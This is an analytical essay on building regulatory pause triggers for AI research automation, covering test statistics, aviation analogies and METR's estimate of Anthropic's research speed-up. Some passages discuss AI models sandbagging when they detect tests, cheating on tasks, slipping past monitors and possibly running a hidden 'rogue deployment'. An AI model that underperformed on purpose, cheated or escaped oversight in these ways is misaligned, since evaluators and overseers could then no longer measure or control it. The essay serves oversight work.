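Most results fall in the middle column, so whether a company must pause depends on who has the burden of proof. If the company must pause only once tests show that its agent is above the bar, an agent with an 85 percent success rate will trigger a pause in 10 percent of tests. If the company must pause unless tests show that the agent is below the bar, the same agent will trigger a pause in 99 percent of tests, and an agent with a 70 percent success rate, which is below the bar, will trigger one in 78 percent.

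More trials reduce this uncertainty. With 100 tasks, 13 or fewer failures show that an agent's success rate is above 80 percent, and 28 or more show that it is below. An agent with a 90 percent success rate would have 13 or fewer failures 88 percent of the time, and one with a 70 percent success rate would have 28 or more failures 70 percent of the time.

Kalra and Paddock assume that a driverless car is no safer than a human driver until evidence shows otherwise, because the dangerous mistake is to overestimate the car's reliability. With a pause trigger, the danger lies in underestimating the agent. A zero-failure test is therefore lenient for AI research, though it would be cautious for cars, because a company can avoid the trigger by running too few trials.

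Putting the burden on the company creates a different temptation, which is to make the agent fail. This is easy to do, since poor tools, a small token budget or a broken scorer can all make an agent look less capable than it is. Kaur also notes that models can deliberately underperform when they detect a test. At a 99 percent bar, a single failure in a planned test of five tasks is enough to show that an agent is below the bar, so one faulty task could decide the result. An evaluator would need to check that the failures were genuine and that the company had seriously tried to get the best performance out of the agent.

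### Lessons from aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers who needed reliability far above 99 percent concluded long ago that testing alone could not prove it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, it would take more than a million years of testing to see one failure with a single copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

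Certifying a research agent is much easier than certifying a flight system, because a required success rate of 99 percent allows ten million times as many failures per attempt. A laboratory can also run hundreds of copies of an agent at once, whereas Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies of a flight system. The copies of an agent need different tasks, though, or their results will be correlated.

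The aviation results are more relevant to irreversible actions. To show that an agent destroys important data at most once in 100,000 tasks, a laboratory would need about 300,000 tasks without such a failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing for critical software but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

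Littlewood and Strigini derived a simple rule that also applies to unsupervised duration. If a system has run for t₀ hours without a failure, and the evaluator knew nothing about its failure rate beforehand, then

$$P(\text{another } t \text{ hours without failure}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

If the failure rate is constant and the work is similar throughout, an agent that has worked for 40 hours without a failure has an even chance of lasting another 40. It would need a record of 360 hours for a 90 percent chance, and 3,960 hours for a 99 percent chance. These records are shorter than the 299 weeks of work in the zero-failure test because the probabilities are best estimates, with no margin for bad luck.

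Fixing an agent after each failure complicates the count, because the fix may introduce a new fault. It also brings diminishing returns, because testers tend to find and fix the most frequent faults first. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold as total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure rule to driverless cars, using the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this and similar estimates for using a normal approximation, which is inaccurate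 when there are few crashes.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars cause no more injuries than human drivers do. AI evaluators could count frequent small mistakes instead of rare disasters. This works only if the small mistakes predict the disasters. Kaur takes this condition from medicine, where a drug can improve a test result without helping patients live longer.

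### What shorter tasks can and cannot show

Shorter tasks are easier to create and time, so a laboratory might hope to certify an agent on one-hour tasks and extrapolate to 40 hours. Under a constant hazard, this saves no human time. A 99 percent success rate on 40-hour tasks corresponds to

$$0.99^{1/40} \approx 99.975\%$$

on one-hour tasks. Certifying that rate takes 11,923 one-hour tasks, almost exactly as many hours as 299 tasks of 40 hours. The evidence depends on the total amount of work that the agent completes without failing, however the laboratory divides it.

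A logistic curve with a slope of 1 gives nearly the same answer. With a slope of 0.6, the agent would need to succeed on only about 99.89 percent of one-hour tasks, and roughly 2,700 trials would be enough to certify that. But if the slope were really 1, an agent that just met this requirement would succeed on about 96 percent of 40-hour tasks instead of 99. The laboratory would have saved more than three quarters of the human time by relying on a slope it hadn't measured for tasks of that length.

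Showing that an agent is still below a bar requires the much weaker assumption that longer tasks of the same kind are no easier. If an agent fails 6 out of 14 eight-hour tasks, its success rate on such tasks is below 80 percent, and it should be no higher on 40-hour tasks. The human baselines would take 112 hours instead of 560. This shortcut stops working once agents rarely fail the shorter tasks. A company would then have to test its agent on long tasks to prove that it was still below the bar.

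## How could the three measures be combined into a trigger, and how could it misfire?

The simplest way to combine the measures is to count an attempt as a success only if the agent produces a good result, gets little help and works alone for long enough. One success rate then covers all three. A trigger based on that rate can still go off too early or too late, so some evaluators and forecasters prefer to measure how much AI speeds up research, as METR did at Anthropic.

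### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and a government could choose others.

| Part of the trigger | Rule |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 different AI research tasks, which an outside evaluator keeps secret; expert judges score 30 of them and programs score the rest |
| Human time | About 40 hours per task for a skilled person who is new to it |
| Success rate | 80 percent |
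| Interventions | At most one per attempt, lasting up to 20 minutes |
| Unsupervised duration | At least four hours between human inputs, unless the agent finishes sooner |
| Cost | At most $4,760 per attempt, the price of 40 hours of expert work at $119 an hour |
| Burden of proof | The company must act unless at least 28 of the 100 attempts fail |

An attempt that breaks any limit counts as a failure, even if the result is excellent. If 90 percent of attempts meet the standard and 85 percent stay within the limits, the share that do both could be from 75 to 85 percent, so the separate averages don't show whether the agent meets an 80 percent bar.

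The duration rule exempts agents that finish early, because a fast agent might do 40 hours of expert work in three hours and would otherwise fail for being too quick. The cost limit excludes agents that succeed only by spending far more than a person would cost. Anthropic's substitution test would allow five times as much spending, or $23,800.

Now suppose the evaluator tests two invented systems.

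| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Results that meet the standard | 93 | 81 |
| Average running time | 30 hours | 6 hours |
| Average interventions per attempt | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Attempts that meet the standard and every limit | 52 | 76 |
| Attempts that count as failures | 48 | 24 |

System C looks more autonomous than System D by success rate and running time, but less autonomous by intervention frequency. System C had 48 failures, which is enough to show that it is below the trigger's bar. System D had 24, which is too few to show this, so its owner must act. If the government instead had to prove that a system was above the bar, the trigger would not apply to System D either, because proof would require 13 failures or fewer.

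The two systems would nevertheless speed up research about equally. Suppose each intervention takes 20 minutes and someone spends four hours checking each attempt. Dividing the human time saved by the human time spent gives

$$\text{C: } \frac{40 \times 0.93}{4 + 0.8} \approx 7.8 \qquad \text{D: } \frac{40 \times 0.81}{4 + 0.1} \approx 7.9$$

Staff spend most of their time on checking, so a few short interventions have little effect on research speed. They matter more for oversight, because staff see System C's work two or three times during a typical run but usually see System D's only after it has finished. A threshold for intervention frequency is therefore better at detecting a loss of oversight than at detecting faster research.

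### All conditions, any condition, or the trend

A trigger that requires every condition misses System C and is also easy to avoid. A company could tell its staff to send two messages during every run, whether or not the agent needed them. To prevent this, the evaluator's staff should give the help during the test, and only when the agent can't continue without it.

A trigger that required only one of the three conditions would have gone off long ago. Google's 11-hour unattended run would have met the duration condition, even though engineers rejected most of the results. A trigger based only on success rate, with unlimited help allowed, could also misfire, because an expert can get good results from quite a poor agent by correcting it often enough.

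A third option is to act before the agent reaches the bar. At the pace of late 2026, agents reach a 50 percent success rate on tasks of a given length 6 to 12 months before they reach 80 percent. A government could make companies start preparing at 50 percent and impose stricter measures at 80. If the safeguards take nine months to build, a company that starts at 50 percent will finish between three months late and three months early, while one that waits for 80 percent will finish nine months late.

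The leading models reached about 50 percent reliability on week-long tasks in November, at least where a program can check the result, so the preparations might already be due. If progress then slowed, companies would have built safeguards earlier than necessary. That mistake would be tolerable for better security or outside access, but serious for a pause.

### Why a reading could be too low

Outside evaluators often have little time and few tasks. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR wanted evidence about research ability and was not checking whether the model had crossed a particular threshold, which would take far more than five tasks. If each task were a single pass-or-fail attempt, the model would have to fail four of the five before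 evaluators could conclude that its success rate was below 80 percent.

Companies can also run their models at a much larger scale than outsiders can. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, puts the difference in computing power at roughly 10,000-fold. That figure is loose, but a test with a small budget can miss what an agent does with a large one. The cost limit in the example has the same weakness, because a company in a race might pay $50,000 for a result that would take a person a week.

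A model might also recognise a test and do badly on purpose. Suppose an agent could complete 85 percent of the tasks, recognises half of them as tests, and deliberately fails a third of those. Its measured success rate would be

$$0.85 \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{3}\right) \approx 71\%$$

With 29 failures, the agent would appear to be below the bar. Reading its written reasoning may help. METR (2025) gave models hidden clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that the model had used it. But an agent may not need written reasoning to give a worse answer than it could.

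The most capable models may not be public at all. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the evaluator got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the spring, but companies grant such access voluntarily. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and horizons double every 3.6 months, its best internal horizon will be about

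$$2^{3/3.6} \approx 1.8$$

times as long as that of a public model on the ordinary trend. A trigger should therefore apply from the day a model starts doing research inside the company, not from its release.

### Why a reading could be too high

Agents sometimes cheat. METR catalogued cases in its own tests in 2025 and found that the models cheated despite being able to identify this as something their users wouldn't want. If an agent completes 70 percent of tasks honestly and cheats undetected on a third of the rest, it will score 80 percent.

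Training on similar tasks can have the same effect. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, and the leading models' horizons were in that range for most of 2025. One or two extra successes could therefore noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. The topics were public, and many of the tasks were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, which developers were training their models on anyway.

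The post also attributed the exponential trend to METR's choice of curve, but its author largely accepted a METR employee's reply that other curves give the same trend. The objection about training is stronger. Keeping the tasks secret only partly addresses it, because a developer can still train on the same kind of task. The 30 judged tasks in the example are harder to train for, though judges make mistakes.

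Careless reviewers can also inflate the success rate. If a reviewer reads half of an agent's reports properly and accepts the other half unread, an agent with a true success rate of 60 percent will appear to have

$$0.5 \times 60\% + 0.5 \times 100\% = 80\%$$

If reviewers approve requests during a run without reading them, and those approvals count as interventions, the agent seems less autonomous because it appears to need help that nobody gave. To catch such reviewers, an evaluator could plant a few faulty reports and unsafe requests among the real ones, and discard the results of anyone who approves them.

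### When one AI supervises another

A company could have a second AI model supervise its research agent, answering questions and correcting mistakes. If these corrections counted as human interventions, the company could stay below the threshold indefinitely while no person looked at the work. It makes more sense to treat the agent and its AI supervisor as a single system and count only interventions by people.

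Under this rule, adding an AI supervisor can push a company over the threshold, because the AI and its supervisor together may succeed more often with less human help. The supervisor does increase the amount of research that happens without people, which is what the threshold is supposed to measure, though counting it may seem to punish a company for being careful. Regulators can still treat a good AI supervisor as a safeguard when they decide what the company must do after crossing the threshold.

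An employee who changes the agent's plan after the monitor flags a problem has intervened, but clicking "continue" on every alert is no better than any other unread approval. The monitor could also miss the activity people most need to know about. METR concluded in the spring that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. A trigger based on company logs would count no interventions in such a group because the logs would not include it.

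### Measuring the effect on progress

The main alternative is to measure how fast AI is improving, regardless of how agents work. METR (2026), in its original review of Anthropic's February risk report, criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR then investigated the speed of research at Anthropic.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that between August 12 and October 29, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor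 received a chance to run them.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |
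| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Main analysis with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, most of the alternative assumptions about task difficulty fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range is a fairer estimate of the index's uncertainty. METR's team was not unanimous about the overall judgment.

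All of these numbers refer to well-specified tasks. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but didn't mention this limit. METR was uncertain how far the benchmark gains carry over to other work.

The key evidence that Anthropic redacted included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said these could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR added that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

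Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities research before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Outsiders have to take much of the estimate on trust, though none of this suggests that it is wrong.

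### Was AI the cause?

METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration applies only to October 2026. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the acceleration.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread of notes by the blogger nostalgebraist, responds to METR's assessment with another explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems in writing. Nobody credited coding agents for that speed-up, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's similar speed-up in late 2025 could be the same change arriving later. This explanation fits the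 public scores, and it would mean that the pace of progress can double without much help from AI. METR's reasons for thinking otherwise are redacted, so the public evidence can't settle the question.

The acceleration could also have been a single jump. Based on public models alone, one can argue that Anthropic's Mythos models were a step up and the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule this out, since including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump fits well if the later trend is also 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. The data probably reflect both a jump and a faster trend.

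Cotra's conclusion that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold depends on the July wording, which requires only that AI plausibly account for much of a doubling. The conclusion could change if the threshold counted only AI's contribution, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put at 1.7 times, below the 2 needed for a doubling. It also depends on the baseline, because Anthropic compares the current pace with its fastest sustained pace before AI helped much, whereas METR used the whole period from March 2024. If the fastest stretch was 20 percent quicker than that period as a whole, a measured acceleration of 1.9 times would be about 1.6 times against Anthropic's baseline.

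Cotra also estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to double progress. AI improves through better algorithms and through more computing power. Suppose each normally contributes equally, as in Anthropic's example of threefold growth in both. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

$$\frac{3 + 1}{1 + 1} = 2$$

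Finding better algorithms in turn requires both researchers and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, researchers have to become

$$3^2 = 9$$

times as productive. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times at first, and perhaps 10 now, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times as fast. That seems to confirm the estimate, but they voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

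A tenfold speed-up is also hard to reconcile with how much people still supervised the work. In August, AI led 26 percent of Anthropic's research. Even if that part took no human time, people would have had to do the other 74 percent about 7.4 times as fast as before to reach a tenfold speed-up overall. Either AI already greatly sped up the work that people still led, or its share grew a great deal by October, or the simple model overstates the speed-up.

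Researchers also disagree about what the finding implies. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats it as strong evidence that AI will automate research sooner and weaker evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the view that extra research labour barely helps. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

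### Why Google found no speed-up

Google's finding of no significant end-to-end speed-up may simply mean that Anthropic has automated more of its work.

METR and Google also measured different things. An end-to-end measure covers every stage of research, including waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next. METR's public estimate is about benchmark scores, which can rise quickly even if the slowest stage of research hasn't changed. Google assessed itself, while METR was an outside assessor and relied partly on evidence it couldn't publish.

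Different baselines could produce the same disagreement. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began growing about 90 percent faster in April 2024. A laboratory that had kept up that pace since then would be moving nearly twice as fast as in 2022 and 2023, but no faster than in 2025. If nostalgebraist is right that each company sped up once, at a different time, the choice of baseline year alone could determine which of them appears to be accelerating.

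### Why forecasters added other measures

The AI Futures Project tries to predict when AI will reach "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its forecasts originally relied on METR's time horizons, which meant deciding how long a horizon such an AI would have. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo cut the required 80 percent horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report. With his estimate of a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by

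$$4 \times \log_2 3 \approx 6.3 \text{ months}$$

In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called this uncertainty a huge weakness and doubted that any finite horizon corresponds to the milestone. Forecasters also disagreed about whether horizons would grow faster than exponentially, which greatly affects the forecast dates. The project therefore added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

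The uplift method extrapolates the uplift minus one, so that a tool that makes no difference scores zero. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and a required uplift of 20. The milestone would then be

$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20 - 1}{2 - 1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

away, in May 2028. The required level matters less here than it does with horizons. The project's full model uses 32 instead of 20, which adds less than four months.

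The current uplift is much harder to estimate. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an April survey, which would put the milestone within 13 months. A METR trial found at most 1.2, which would put it 33 months away. METR thinks its result is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part, and employees of an AI company may be too optimistic. The forecasters' new approach replaces an uncertain threshold with a measurement that is also uncertain, which is an improvement only because better trials could reduce the uncertainty.

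Revenue is easier to observe but further from research. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, shows that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Because Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company was growing faster than before.

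In August, all three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. METR's assessment then surprised them, because even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. They now think an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. This is a large change to base mainly on one assessment, and the best evidence for that assessment is secret.

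### Which kind of measure would have warned first?

Measures of autonomy can in principle warn earlier than measures of the speed of progress, because an evaluator can test a model as soon as it exists, while a change in speed takes months to show up. On METR's chart, Anthropic's index has recently risen by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay. If that is 1.9 times the old rate, this near-doubling adds only about 3.4 points in three months. Two versions of what dprkay takes to be the same model differed by half that amount. The acceleration METR described began around October 2025, and METR's estimate became public 13 months later.

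An autonomy trigger warns earlier only if its thresholds are low enough. The worked example at the start would probably have missed the rough doubling of progress at Anthropic. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, and the leading public models' 80 percent horizon was probably 4 to 10 hours, far short of the example's 40.

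A bar of 50 percent on eight-hour tasks would have worked better. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, so it would probably have set off that trigger about nine months before METR published its assessment. But few people would have chosen such a low bar beforehand. In 2025, METR was looking for a tenfold speed-up of researchers and considered even 20 hours too short.

Measures of progress avoid this guesswork and are closer to what people worry about, but they depend on the company's cooperation. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of two, but according to Brinsa, the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's assessment without the same confidential records, whereas an outside evaluator with access to a model can repeat a test on secret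 tasks, and a second evaluator can check the result.

A government could use both an autonomy test before each model starts doing research inside a company and a yearly assessment of progress. If progress doubled while models were still failing the autonomy test, the test's threshold would be too high, and the government could lower it before testing the next model.
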